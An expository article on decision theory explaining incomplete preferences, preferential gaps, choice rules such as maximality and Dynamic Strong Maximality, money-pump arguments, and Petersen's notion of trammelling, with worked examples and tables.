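# Trammelling of incomplete preferences: what it is and when it can make an agent's choices collapse

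## Preferences with gaps and how an agent chooses from them

In decision theory, an agent (a person, firm or machine) has incomplete preferences when it does not rank some pairs of options, meaning that it neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. The agent is free to choose either option from such a pair. Trammelling is the loss of that freedom through repeated choice, as the options the agent took or turned down earlier restrict what it may pick later. If the agent lost enough of this freedom, it would act as though it ranked every pair. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, assumes that all agents rank every pair. Whether trammelling goes that far depends on how gaps in preferences are defined and on the rule the agent uses to choose.

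### The preferential gap and the sweetening test

The basic notion is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, in symbols X ≽ Y, when it regards X as at least as good as Y. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, builds the other relations from this one, without assuming that it connects every pair:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
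- It is indifferent between X and Y (X ~ Y) when both hold.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y when neither holds. The two options are then incomparable for that agent.

Preferences are complete when they have no gaps.

From the outside, a gap looks much like indifference, since in both cases the agent might take either option. A small improvement to one option can tell them apart, because it would break indifference but need not close a gap. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes a traveller who can choose a scuba diving holiday or a safari and finds their pleasures impossible to compare. The traveller likes money, and so prefers scuba with $50 of spending money to scuba alone, but still has no preference between scuba with the $50 and the safari.

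Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls an option a sweetening of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about, and a souring if it is instead certainly worse in such a respect. Let A+ be a sweetening of A, let A− be a souring of A, and let B be incomparable to all three. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, the two would be equally good, so A+ would have to be better than B, even if the sweetening were only one extra cent. An agent that prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B is therefore not indifferent between A and B.

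For the same reason, no single utility function can capture such preferences. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal numbers, anchovy would have the same number as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal numbers, even though the person prefers pepperoni.

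The test assumes that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. This is plausible but disputable. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which conditions of rationality such arguments need to reveal incompleteness.

Seamus Bradley thinks that a rational agent may have gaps in its preferences. Gaps can arise because the goods are good in ways that do not compare, because the agent has poor access to its own preferences, because the goods themselves are indeterminate, or because they are bets on events to which the agent assigns no exact probability. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had already shown that a utility theory parallel to the standard one is possible without assuming that any two alternatives are comparable. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), however,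 records an old defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". Gustafsson defends each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with a sure loss. The economist Peter Hammond also defends completeness, arguing that behaviour that avoids regrettable consequences throughout a decision problem has to rest on relations that are complete and transitive (transitive meaning that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z).

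### Completions and sets of utility functions

A completion of an agent's preferences is a ranking of all the options that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills the gaps. Take the options A+, A and B. The agent's only preference is for A+ over A, so a completion must keep that and find a place for B. Three completions do so without ties:

- B ≻ A+ ≻ A
- A+ ≻ B ≻ A
- A+ ≻ A ≻ B

Two more put B level with A+ or level with A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023), which proves theorems about agents with gaps, counts the same five for a case with the same structure. None of the five represents the agent accurately, because each settles how B compares with A+ and A, which the agent's own preferences leave open. The gap appears only when the five are compared and found to disagree about B.

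This suggests a way to write incomplete preferences down. In place of one utility function, use a set of them, and let the agent weakly prefer X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y:

X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in the set.

Two functions are enough for the running example.

| | A− | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
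| u₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and A above A−, so the agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−. But u₁ ranks B lowest and u₂ ranks it highest, so the agent has a gap between B and each of the other options. Improving A to A+ does not close the gap. Some theorems require the full set of completions even where two functions would be enough to determine the ranking. Petersen uses such a theorem, though he grants that the full set is not always necessary for bare rankings.

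Authors interpret the functions differently. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers a group of people who decide by unanimity, each with their own utilities and probabilities. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, Mandler (2025) considers a single person who thinks several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide and reaches no verdict where they conflict. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe a use of the same mathematics that is easy to confuse with these. An analyst who knows only a few of a person's preferences counts X as necessarily better than Y if X comes out better in every model that fits them. A gap of that sort may lie only in the analyst's information, and further questions could close it, whereas trammelling concerns gaps in the agent's own preferences.

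When outcomes are uncertain, each member of the set becomes a pair of functions, one for probabilities and one for values. The agent prefers one gamble to another when the first has the higher expected value under every pair. Petersen mostly keeps the probabilities fixed, so that gaps come from the agent's values alone.

### Rules for a single choice

An agent's preferences don't determine what it may choose without a choice rule, which takes the available options and returns the permissible ones. The textbook rule, optimality, permits any option that the agent weakly prefers to every other available option. This rule can fail when preferences have gaps. If there is a gap between A and B and they are the only options, optimality permits neither, because the agent weakly prefers neither to the other. Richard Bradley objects that incomparability should normally leave an agent free to choose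 either option, not forbid both.

Maximality fixes this problem by permitting any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available option to it. If the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, it may choose either. If A+ becomes available, and the agent prefers it to A but not to B, the agent may no longer choose A but may still choose B. This pattern occurs only when preferences have gaps. An agent with a complete ranking that may choose either A or B must be indifferent between them, so it must prefer any option that is better than A to B as well.

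Strong maximality is Richard Bradley's own proposal, and it matters only when preferences are not transitive. His example is a teacher who has interval scores for three students:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping scores in a subject as a draw. Ann beats Bob in maths and draws with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol each beat the other in one subject, and the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol draw in both subjects, and the teacher makes no comparison between them. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley sees nothing irrational in her not doing so, since the scores do not separate the two.

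If the teacher has to pick one of the three for a prize, maximality permits Ann and Carol, since she ranks nobody above either of them. But it rules out Bob, whom she regards as exactly as good as Carol. Strong maximality avoids this by first removing every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available one. It then removes any option that the agent regards as equal to one already removed, and repeats this until no more can be removed. Bob is removed because the teacher prefers Ann, and Carol is removed because the teacher regards her as equal to Bob, which leaves only Ann.

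Bradley proves that the two rules always give the same answer when preferences are transitive. The preferences over A+, A, A− and B are transitive, so calling one of these options "strongly maximal" means that the agent prefers no available option to it.

The usual minimum requirement for an agent that gives up transitivity is Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it may not strictly prefer Z to X, and the same holds for longer chains. Suzumura proved that preferences have a complete and transitive completion exactly when they meet this condition, and *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) states the theorem in full. The teacher's preferences meet it and have only one such completion, which ranks Ann first and Bob and Carol equal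 below her. Bradley shows that, when there are finitely many options, strong maximality leaves at least one permissible option in every menu if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

### Trees, plans and what a choice reveals

Trammelling requires more than one choice, and a series of choices is usually represented as a decision tree. Petersen's version, adapted from Hammond, has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; natural nodes, where chance or the state of the world determines the branch; and terminal nodes, where the tree ends in an outcome. In a small tree without natural nodes, for example, the agent can either stop at the start and receive A, or go on and choose between A+ and B.

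A plan specifies what to do at every point of the tree that the plan may reach. This tree offers three plans: stop, go on and take A+, or go on and take B. Maximality applies to plans as it does to single options. It rules out stopping, because another plan leads to A+, and permits both plans that go on. If a coin toss is added after the decision to go on, with a choice between A+ and B on heads and between A and B on tails, there are five plans, because a plan for going on must specify a choice for each outcome of the toss.

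Richard Bradley distinguishes the option an agent actually takes from the options that are permissible or mandatory for it. An option is permissible if the agent's preferences, through its choice rule, allow it, and mandatory if they allow no other. When more than one option is permissible, the choice between them is arbitrary, and preferences alone do not explain it. Habit might, or the way someone presented the options. In Bradley's example, a person takes a banana when an apple was also available. An observer can conclude only that the banana was permissible, because the apple may have been permissible too. For the same reason, the fact that people always choose in the end is a poor argument for completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences also chooses, and its choice does not show whether the alternative was permissible.

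Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, and it moves exactly like a mule that prefers hay. But at the outset, both options were permissible. Similarly, an agent with a preference gap between A+ and B may take B from a menu of A+, A and B, then take A+ the next time it faces the same menu. If it strictly preferred B to A+, it would have to take B again.

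## What trammelling is and how it would show in behaviour

An observer cannot see which other options an agent was free to take, so they can easily miss a loss of freedom or report one that did not happen.

### Petersen's definition and the Trammelling Concern

Sami Petersen coined the term "trammelling" in 2023, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, to mean the shrinking of the set of permissible options as a result of repeated choice. In ordinary English, to trammel someone is to hamper them. Petersen has since said that the term is not standard. His paper on the wider subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

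Because the definition is about permissible options, an agent that happens to pick B every time is not trammelled, as long as its choice rule still allows it to pick A+. The set of permissible options also has to shrink because of the agent's earlier choices. If a shop stops selling A+, or starts selling something the agent prefers to A+, then A+ is no longer a permissible choice, but this isn't trammelling because the agent's earlier choices didn't cause it.

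The Trammelling Concern is Petersen's name for an objection to his own rule for choosing over time, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). An agent that follows DSM picks a plan that is undominated, meaning that the agent now prefers no other available plan to it, and that was not previously worse than another undominated plan. The objection is that certain series of choices, or enough varied ones, would eventually make this agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and his critics dispute whether the important question is what the agent does, as in this objection, or what it may do, as in the definition of trammelling.

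### Three meanings of collapse

Someone who says that an agent's incomplete preferences have collapsed could be making any of these claims:

- The permissible options have shrunk. Where the agent's rule used to allow several incomparable options, it now allows fewer, perhaps only one.
- The agent's behaviour fits one ranking. After it adopts a plan, everything it does is what an agent with some particular complete ranking would do.
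- The gap is undetectable. No set of choices that the agent would make, on any menu or occasion, conflicts with complete preferences.

Behaviour can fit a single ranking even when no permissible option has been lost. Suppose an agent knows that it will choose one of A+, A and B on each of three days and keep everything it picks. It cares only about the collection it ends up with, and replacing any item with a better one improves the collection. Of the 27 possible plans, Maximality permits the eight that never include A, because any plan that includes A is worse than the same plan with A+ in its place.

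Suppose the agent plans to take B every day. It then acts exactly like an agent that ranks B above A+ and A+ above A, but it hasn't lost any freedom. On the third morning, when it has two Bs, it may add either a third B or an A+, just as it could have planned to do at the start.

By contrast, another agent decides one day at a time and has a rule against reversing an earlier choice. On the first day it may take A+ or B. Once it has taken B, it must take B on the other two days. Both agents end up with three Bs, but only this one has been trammelled.

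Every plan that maximality permits fits some complete ranking of the plans. Since the agent prefers no other plan to the one it picked, an observer can move that plan to the top of the ranking without reversing any of the agent's preferences. This is also true of mixed plans. If the agent takes B, then A+, then B again, its choices fit a ranking in which A+ and B are level and both are above A. So if an agent's behaviour fits a complete ranking after it has settled on a plan, that is very weak evidence that its gaps have closed. Petersen similarly says that one can always rationalise a decision afterwards, and that the hard part is predicting the next one.

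A gap can also be undetectable when the set of permissible options hasn't shrunk. For example, an agent might always break deadlocks in favour of B out of habit. Its rule would still permit A+, but no observer would see it take A+ when B was available. Conversely, an agent may lose some of its permissible options and still have gaps that show up in its choices.

### Partial and full completion

An agent's preferences become fully complete when every gap closes, and partially complete when only some do. If an agent choosing among A+, A and B has only one preference, for A+ over A, then five complete rankings of the options fit that preference. Each gap that closes rules out some of them.

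| What the agent has come to prefer | Complete rankings still possible | What it may take from A+, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5 | A+ or B |
| B to A | 3 | A+ or B |
| B to A+ | 1 | B |

The middle row shows partial completion, because the agent has to choose B when the only alternative is A but is still free to choose between A+ and B. The last row shows full completion. The agent now prefers B to A+, and because A+ is better than A, it also prefers B to A.

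Losing even one gap could matter a great deal if somebody was relying on it, though many gaps could close without anyone caring. Petersen argues that preferences will not become fully complete under his rule, and that we should ask whether gaps "will disappear in a way that matters".

### How choices can reveal a gap

A single choice of B over A+ doesn't show that A+ was impermissible, since both options may have been permissible. Petersen points out that behaviour can reveal that an agent has some property, reveal that it lacks it, or do neither, and most single choices do neither. Choices between gambles are even harder to interpret because they also depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent may turn down a gamble because it dislikes the prize or because it thinks the prize is unlikely.

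A better approach is to write down a ranking that explains the choices so far and check what it predicts for a new menu. In Petersen's example, an agent chooses from A+, A and B. He represents it as preferring A+ to A and having a gap between B and each of them, so he predicts it will take either A+ or B. A rival theory, on which A+ and B are equally good, makes the same prediction. The agent is then offered a new menu of A+, B and B+, where B+ is a sweetening of B.

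| Menu | Prediction if there is a gap | Prediction if A+ and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ |

The sweetening would break a tie between A+ and B, but it leaves a gap open.

Two choices can therefore be enough to reveal a gap. Suppose the agent takes B on one occasion when A+ was available, and takes A+ on another when B+ was available. If it chose by a complete and transitive ranking, it would have to rank B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+. It would then have to rank B at least as high as B+. Since it prefers B+ to B, no such ranking can account for both choices.

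The argument assumes the observer already knows that the agent prefers B+ to B. A few choices between just those two could support this. It also assumes that neither choice was a mistake and that the agent's preferences didn't change between the two choices. An agent with complete preferences could make the same two choices if its preferences changed overnight. If the agent kept making the same choices when the menus were repeated in mixed order, this explanation would be less plausible, because its preferences would have to change back and forth in step with the menus.

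### Why the occasions have to be separate

This test can miss an agent's preferential gaps if the agent plans ahead, as another of Petersen's examples shows. The agent first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both items it picks. It knows about both choices from the start, and it compares the possible pairs item by item, matching the items in whichever order suits the comparison. It could end up with any of four pairs.

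| Pair | If there is a gap between A and B+ | If A and B+ are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | Permissible | Permissible |
| A, then B | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| B+, then A+ | Permissible | Permissible |
| B+, then B | Permissible | Not permissible |

Petersen uses the last row to separate the two theories. If A and B+ were equally good, A would be better than B, and so A+ would be better than B too. The agent would then have to take A+ at the second step. An observer who assumed indifference would therefore rule out the pair of B+ and B, which an agent with gaps may well choose.

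But taking B+ and then B would still not prove that the agent has a gap. It would only rule out indifference between A and B+, because an agent that ranks both B+ and B above A+ and A would make the same two choices. The only pair that no complete ranking can explain is A followed by B, where the agent passes up B+ for A and then A+ for B. This is also the only pair that maximality forbids an agent with gaps to choose, because choosing differently at both steps would have given it A+ and B+, which are better than A and B respectively. So if the agent plans the two choices together, it avoids the only combination that would reveal its gaps.

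The gaps can still show up if the agent faces the whole problem more than once and does not plan the runs together. Suppose it takes A and then A+ on one run, choosing A over B+, and takes B+ and then B on another, choosing B over A+. Each run on its own fits some complete ranking, but no single ranking fits both.

The example also shows that the definition of trammelling depends on whether one counts the options on a single menu or whole plans. If the agent faced only the menu of A+ and B, it could take either. Once it has taken A in the first step, taking B would leave it with the forbidden pair. One could therefore say that, on the second menu, the earlier choice ruled out B. Petersen instead counts the whole plans that were permissible at the start. Taking A and then B was never one of them, so on his count the agent has lost nothing.

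### Other signs of a gap

Some economists look for gaps by letting people postpone a decision. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, a dissertation, tests completeness experimentally, on the assumption that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if they would strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now. The method suits people who are unsure of their tastes and expect to learn more about them. It could miss a gap that an agent expects to last however long it reflects, because the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

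Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, presents a model that doesn't assume complete preferences and accounts for deferral, the attraction effect and status quo bias, three familiar patterns in human choice. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B makes people more likely to choose A. Status quo bias is a tendency to stay with what one already has.

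Status quo bias can produce the pair of choices in the previous example. Suppose a person who owns A refuses to swap it for B+, and at another time, when they own B, refuses to swap it for A+. If they care only about the final outcomes, no complete ranking fits both refusals. If they also dislike the effort of swapping, a complete ranking might fit, because keeping A would then be better than swapping something else for it. Before drawing a conclusion, an observer would need to make swapping effortless or make the improvements large enough to outweigh the effort. Researchers who study AI agents are especially interested in a related test of whether an agent will give something up to move between outcomes that it supposedly does not rank.

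### How to tell that a gap has closed

While there is a gap between A+ and B, an agent may take B over A+ at one time and A+ over B+ at another. If the gap closes, these reversals should stop. If the agent has come to prefer B to A+, it will never take A+ when B or B+ is available. If it has become indifferent between them, it may still take either when those are the only options, but slightly improving either option will make the agent always choose it, so it will always take B+ over A+.

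One pair of incompatible choices can reveal a preferential gap, but no number of compatible choices can prove that the gap has closed. Suppose an agent takes B over A+ ten times in a row. If it were tossing a fair coin each time, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, so an observer who knew about the coin could be fairly confident that something had changed. But an agent with a preferential gap doesn't have to choose at random. It may have a habit of taking B, or it may take whichever option is listed first. Changing the order of the options would show whether the agent was following the list, but a fixed habit of taking B would still look the same as a preference for it.

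Even if an observer could establish that the gap had closed, they would still need evidence that earlier choices closed it, as trammelling requires. They could compare agents that have already made a series of choices with otherwise identical agents that have not. If the inexperienced agents sometimes take A+ and sometimes B, while the experienced agents always take B, experience is a plausible cause of the difference. An experimenter could decide at random which agents face the earlier choices, then compare everyone in the two groups, whatever they chose. Comparing only agents that took B before with agents that took A+ before would be a mistake, because those that took B may have had a habit of doing so from the beginning. Their earlier choices would then reflect the habit and would not have restricted the later ones.

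## How refusing losses lets past choices bind later ones

An agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off through a series of swaps, even though it was free to make each one. It can avoid this by taking its earlier choices into account, but then it has to give up some options it would otherwise be free to take.

### The single-souring money pump

Suppose an agent holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader will then offer to swap B for A−. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

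- At the first offer, the agent has a gap between A and B, so it may keep A or swap.
- At the second offer, it has a gap between B and A−, so it may keep B or swap.

If the agent makes both swaps, it ends up with A−, when it could have kept A by refusing to trade. If A is a painting and A− is the same painting with $10 less in the bank, the agent has paid $10 for something it already owned. Ruth Chang suggested this case in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each offer would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

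A trader could not rely on this to make money, because the agent might stop after the first swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. In a non-forcing pump, the agent can rationally go along at every step, but can also rationally refuse at some step.

Gustafsson's opening story shows how much worse an agent with cyclic preferences can fare. In 1955, an academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. They prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. Someone who considers each offer on its own has to accept it every time.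 Looking ahead would defeat this scheme, but he constructs another in which looking ahead leads the agent to pay at the first offer.

The academic's preferences violate transitivity, while those of the painting's owner are only incomplete. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if it is immune to all forcing pumps. An opportunistic agent is immune to non-forcing pumps too, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit it. He proves that an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable if it applies strong maximality to one choice at a time and faces no uncertainty. Forcing such an agent into a loss would require the kind of cycle that Suzumura consistency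 rules out. The single-souring pump needs no such cycle, so the agent can still fall into it and needs a further rule to be opportunistic.

### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends such a rule in *There are no coherence theorems*. Under this rule, which we call the memory rule, an agent that has turned down an option must never choose anything it considers strictly worse than that option.

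When the agent in the pump swaps A for B, it turns down A. Because it prefers A to A−, it may not then swap B for A−, so it must keep B. It may accept or refuse the first swap, so it can end up with A or B, but never A−. An otherwise identical agent that had never held A could choose either B or A− at the second offer. Turning down A therefore leaves the first agent with fewer permissible options at that offer. On Petersen's count, which is of whole plans, the agent loses no freedom, because a plan to make both swaps was never permissible.

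Thornley proves that the memory rule never makes an agent choose against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between X and Y. The rule forbids X because the agent prefers A to X, so the agent has to take Y. If it preferred X to Y, then by transitivity it would also prefer A to Y. Both options would then be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. Thornley adds that when an agent doesn't know which offers are coming, its losses may be due to ignorance rather than a flaw in its preferences.

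An agent that follows the rule can still make choices that reveal a gap in its preferences. Suppose it swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. The rule allows all three choices, because the agent never takes anything worse than an option it has turned down, but no complete ranking fits them all.

### The caprice rule

The memory rule applies only to options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't stop the agent from missing a later gain. Suppose an agent that holds A can swap it for B and then swap B for A+. If it refuses the first swap, it is left with A when it could have had A+. The memory rule allows this refusal because the agent hasn't yet turned down anything better than A. A policy of swapping only for something strictly better would protect the agent from the single-souring pump, but it would do even worse here, because the agent would keep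 A every time.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson used the name "caprice" for a rule that applies to agents with several probability functions. *Decision making under indeterminacy* uses Caprice and a second rule, Randomize, to link unsettled states of mind to action in its account of agents whose responses to a decision vary. Thornley adapted caprice to preferences with gaps. In this version, the agent compares the final results of all the sequences of swaps available to it. It rules out a sequence if another sequence's result is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It may then choose any remaining sequence.

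The two utility functions from the earlier example disagree only about B. If the offers are B and then A−, both functions give keeping A a higher value than ending up with A−. If the offers are B and then A+, both give ending up with A+ a higher value than keeping A.

| Offers to an agent that holds A | Possible results | Memory rule forbids | Caprice forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A− | A, B or A− | A− | A− |
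| B, then A+ | A, B or A+ | Nothing | A |

With the second pair of offers, caprice requires the agent to swap A for B, then lets it keep B or take A+. But to follow caprice, the agent needs to know which offers are coming, whereas it can apply the memory rule using a record of its past choices. Under DSM, Petersen's own rule, the agent also chooses among whole plans.

Gaps in an agent's probabilities raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent assigns no exact probability to rain. Someone offers it a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. The agent could reasonably refuse either bet on its own, but refusing both passes up the $5 it would gain from accepting both, whatever the weather. An agent that evaluates whole sequences of choices, as caprice requires, may still refuse the first bet but must then accept the second.

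In 2010, Adam Elga used a puzzle of this kind to argue that no acceptable decision rule for imprecise probabilities gives the intuitively correct result. Sud (2013) argues that one does, but then offers a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid, so a rule that handles one series of offers may fail on another.

### A longer series of swaps

With only A, A− and B, it is hard to see how far the memory rule could close gaps, so this example uses six options in two groups. The agent prefers a1 to a2 and a2 to a3, and likewise b1 to b2 and b2 to b3. It has a gap between every a and every b. For the traveller who could not compare scuba diving with a safari, the a's might be scuba holidays with $100, $50 and no spending money, and the b's might be safaris with the same amounts.

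The traveller starts with a2, swaps it for b2, swaps b2 for a1, and then swaps a1 for b1. There is a gap between the two options in each swap, and the memory rule allows all three swaps. The table shows what the traveller would have to refuse at each stage.

| Holds | Refuses as worse than what it holds | Refuses as worse than what it gave up | May still accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | a3 | None | a1, b1, b2, b3 |
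| b2 | b3 | a3 | a1, a2, b1 |
| a1 | a2, a3 | a3, b3 | b1, b2 |
| b1 | b2, b3 | a2, a3, b3 | a1 |

By the end, a1 is the only one of the five other holidays the traveller may accept. Ordinary preference already excludes b2 and b3, since the traveller holds b1. Only the memory rule excludes a2 and a3. A traveller who held b1 and had never given up a scuba holiday could accept either.

The first two swaps make no difference to the result. If the traveller had started with a1 and swapped it once for b1, the same offers would be off limits at the end. Which offers are off limits depends only on the best holiday of each kind that the traveller has given up.

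Now suppose the traveller swaps b1 back for a1, and so has given up the best holiday of each kind at some point. There are nine ways to pair a scuba holiday with a safari, and the traveller started out with a gap in every pair. If someone now offered each pair as a separate menu, the memory rule would give these results:

- Between a1 and b1, the traveller may still take either.
- In the four pairs that contain just one of a1 and b1, the traveller must take that one.
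- In the four pairs that contain neither, the traveller may not take either holiday.

The choice between a1 and b1 stays open however often the traveller swaps them, and Petersen proves a general bound of this kind. The last four pairs are more troublesome. Suppose the travel firm unexpectedly cancels its two best holidays and makes the traveller choose between a2 and b2, with no refund. The rule forbids a2 because the traveller has turned down a1, and it forbids b2 because the traveller has turned down b1, so neither option is permitted.

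If the firm had cancelled one swap earlier, the traveller would have been holding b1 and would never have turned it down, so the rule would have forbidden a2 and required b2. It seems odd that one more swap between the two best holidays should affect a choice between two lesser ones.

This doesn't contradict Thornley's proof, which assumes that the agent knows what is coming. A traveller who knew about the cancellation would also have known that a1 and b1 were never available, so giving them up would not have meant turning down anything better. But an agent that can be surprised needs an addition to the rule. The simplest is to suspend the rule whenever it would forbid every option on the menu, and let the agent choose by maximality. The traveller could then take either a2 or b2. With this addition, the swaps have settled four of the nine pairs and left five open, though four of those five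 matter only when both of the best holidays are unavailable.

### Should past choices matter?

Imagine two people who each own B and can swap it for A−. One got B by giving up A, and the other found it in an attic. They have the same preferences and the same options, but the memory rule forbids only the first person to swap. According to Gustafsson, a difference in their pasts cannot justify treating them differently. He accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. On this principle, the first person should treat A as a sunk cost because they can no longer get it.

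If he is right, no earlier choice can make a later one irrational, and a rational agent can't be trammelled in the way the memory rule trammels it. The agent then needs another way to avoid the single-souring pump. Gustafsson argues that its mistake is the first swap, where it turns down A, which it prefers to A−. The second swap is not a mistake, because the agent does not prefer B to A−. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep B. On his view, an agent that knows it will later be offered A− should keep A as a precaution.

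This precaution also limits the agent's freedom, since it must choose A over B at the first offer even though the two are incomparable. But this limit comes from a future offer, so it isn't trammelling.

The precaution doesn't protect the agent for long either, as Gustafsson himself shows with his Precaution Money Pump. Let A−− be a souring of A−, and B− a souring of B. The agent has a gap between each version of A and each version of B. It starts with A and gets up to four offers in turn. If it accepts one, the series ends, and if it refuses them all, it keeps A.

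1. Swap A for A−.
2. Swap A for A−−.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B−.

The agent works backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, it has a gap between A and B−, so it might end up with either.
- At the third, accepting gives it B for certain. Refusing might leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. As a precaution, it accepts.
- At the second, it is therefore really choosing between A−− and B, and might take either.
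- At the first, accepting gives it A− for certain. Refusing might leave it with A−−, and the agent no longer expects to be able to keep A. As a precaution, it accepts.

The agent ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing everything. Unlike the single-souring pump, this one is forcing, and Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete.

The memory rule would block the pump, which works only on an agent that will ignore its earlier refusals. If the agent refuses B at the third offer, the rule forbids it to accept B− at the fourth, so it is certain to keep A. If it refuses A− at the first offer, the rule forbids it to accept A−− at the second. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. The agent prefers A to A− and does not consider B worse than A−, so it has no reason to accept A−.

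Gustafsson discusses a similar rule to the memory rule, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent that has adopted a plan follows it unless it prefers not to. He grants that this never makes an agent choose against its preferences. An agent with circular preferences would have to do so if it tried to avoid losses by sticking to a plan. He also grants that the approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to follow it, but he sees no reason why it should. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer. Its only reason for not planning to end up with B− was that it could have had B instead. It can no longer have B, so taking B− now doesn't seem irrational.

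One could reply that the agent needs no such requirement. When it has a gap between two options, it may choose either, so it can make a habit of deciding based on what it turned down before. Even by Gustafsson's standards, keeping B at the second offer of the single-souring pump is rational. He answers that the habit doesn't excuse the first swap, because his argument against that swap doesn't assume anything about what the agent expects to do later. So the swap would be irrational even if the agent were certain that it would keep B.

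That answer is much more convincing about what rationality requires than about whether the agent will lose anything, since an agent that reliably follows the habit will end up with A or B. Thornley is concerned with the losses. He is responding to the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences because they will avoid such losses. That claim fails if they could avoid the losses without complete preferences.

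Another reply includes the past in the description of the outcomes. An agent might treat "A− when I could have had A" as a different outcome from plain A−, and prefer B to it. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. He also points out that, without limits on how finely outcomes may be described, any series of choices could count as rational. The reply would also change why the agent keeps B at the second offer. The agent would prefer B to the A− on offer, so there would be no preferential gap between them for its earlier choice to close.

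## Planning ahead when all the options are known

An agent that can see a whole decision tree can compare complete plans instead of judging each offer on its own. This helps it avoid what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns well but the series as a whole does not. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the agent chooses among complete plans. He argues that such an agent keeps the gaps in its preferences, while his critics think it gives them up when it makes its plan.

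### The two clauses of DSM

As *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states the rule, DSM permits a plan at a given point in the tree if and only if:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, which for transitive preferences means that the agent prefers no other available plan to it; and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

In the single-souring money pump, an agent that holds A can swap it for B and then swap B for A−. DSM treats the three plans as follows.

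| Plan | At the start | After the first swap, clause (a) | After the first swap, clause (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Permissible | No longer available | No longer available |
| Swap once and keep B | Permissible | Passes | Passes |
| Swap twice and end with A− | Not permissible, because A is better | Passes, because A has gone | Fails |

One plan was more choiceworthy than another if it was permissible at the earlier point and the other was not. Clause (b) therefore removes A−, even though the agent has never preferred B to A−. If "more choiceworthy" just meant "preferred", the clause would not remove A−, and the agent could end up with it.

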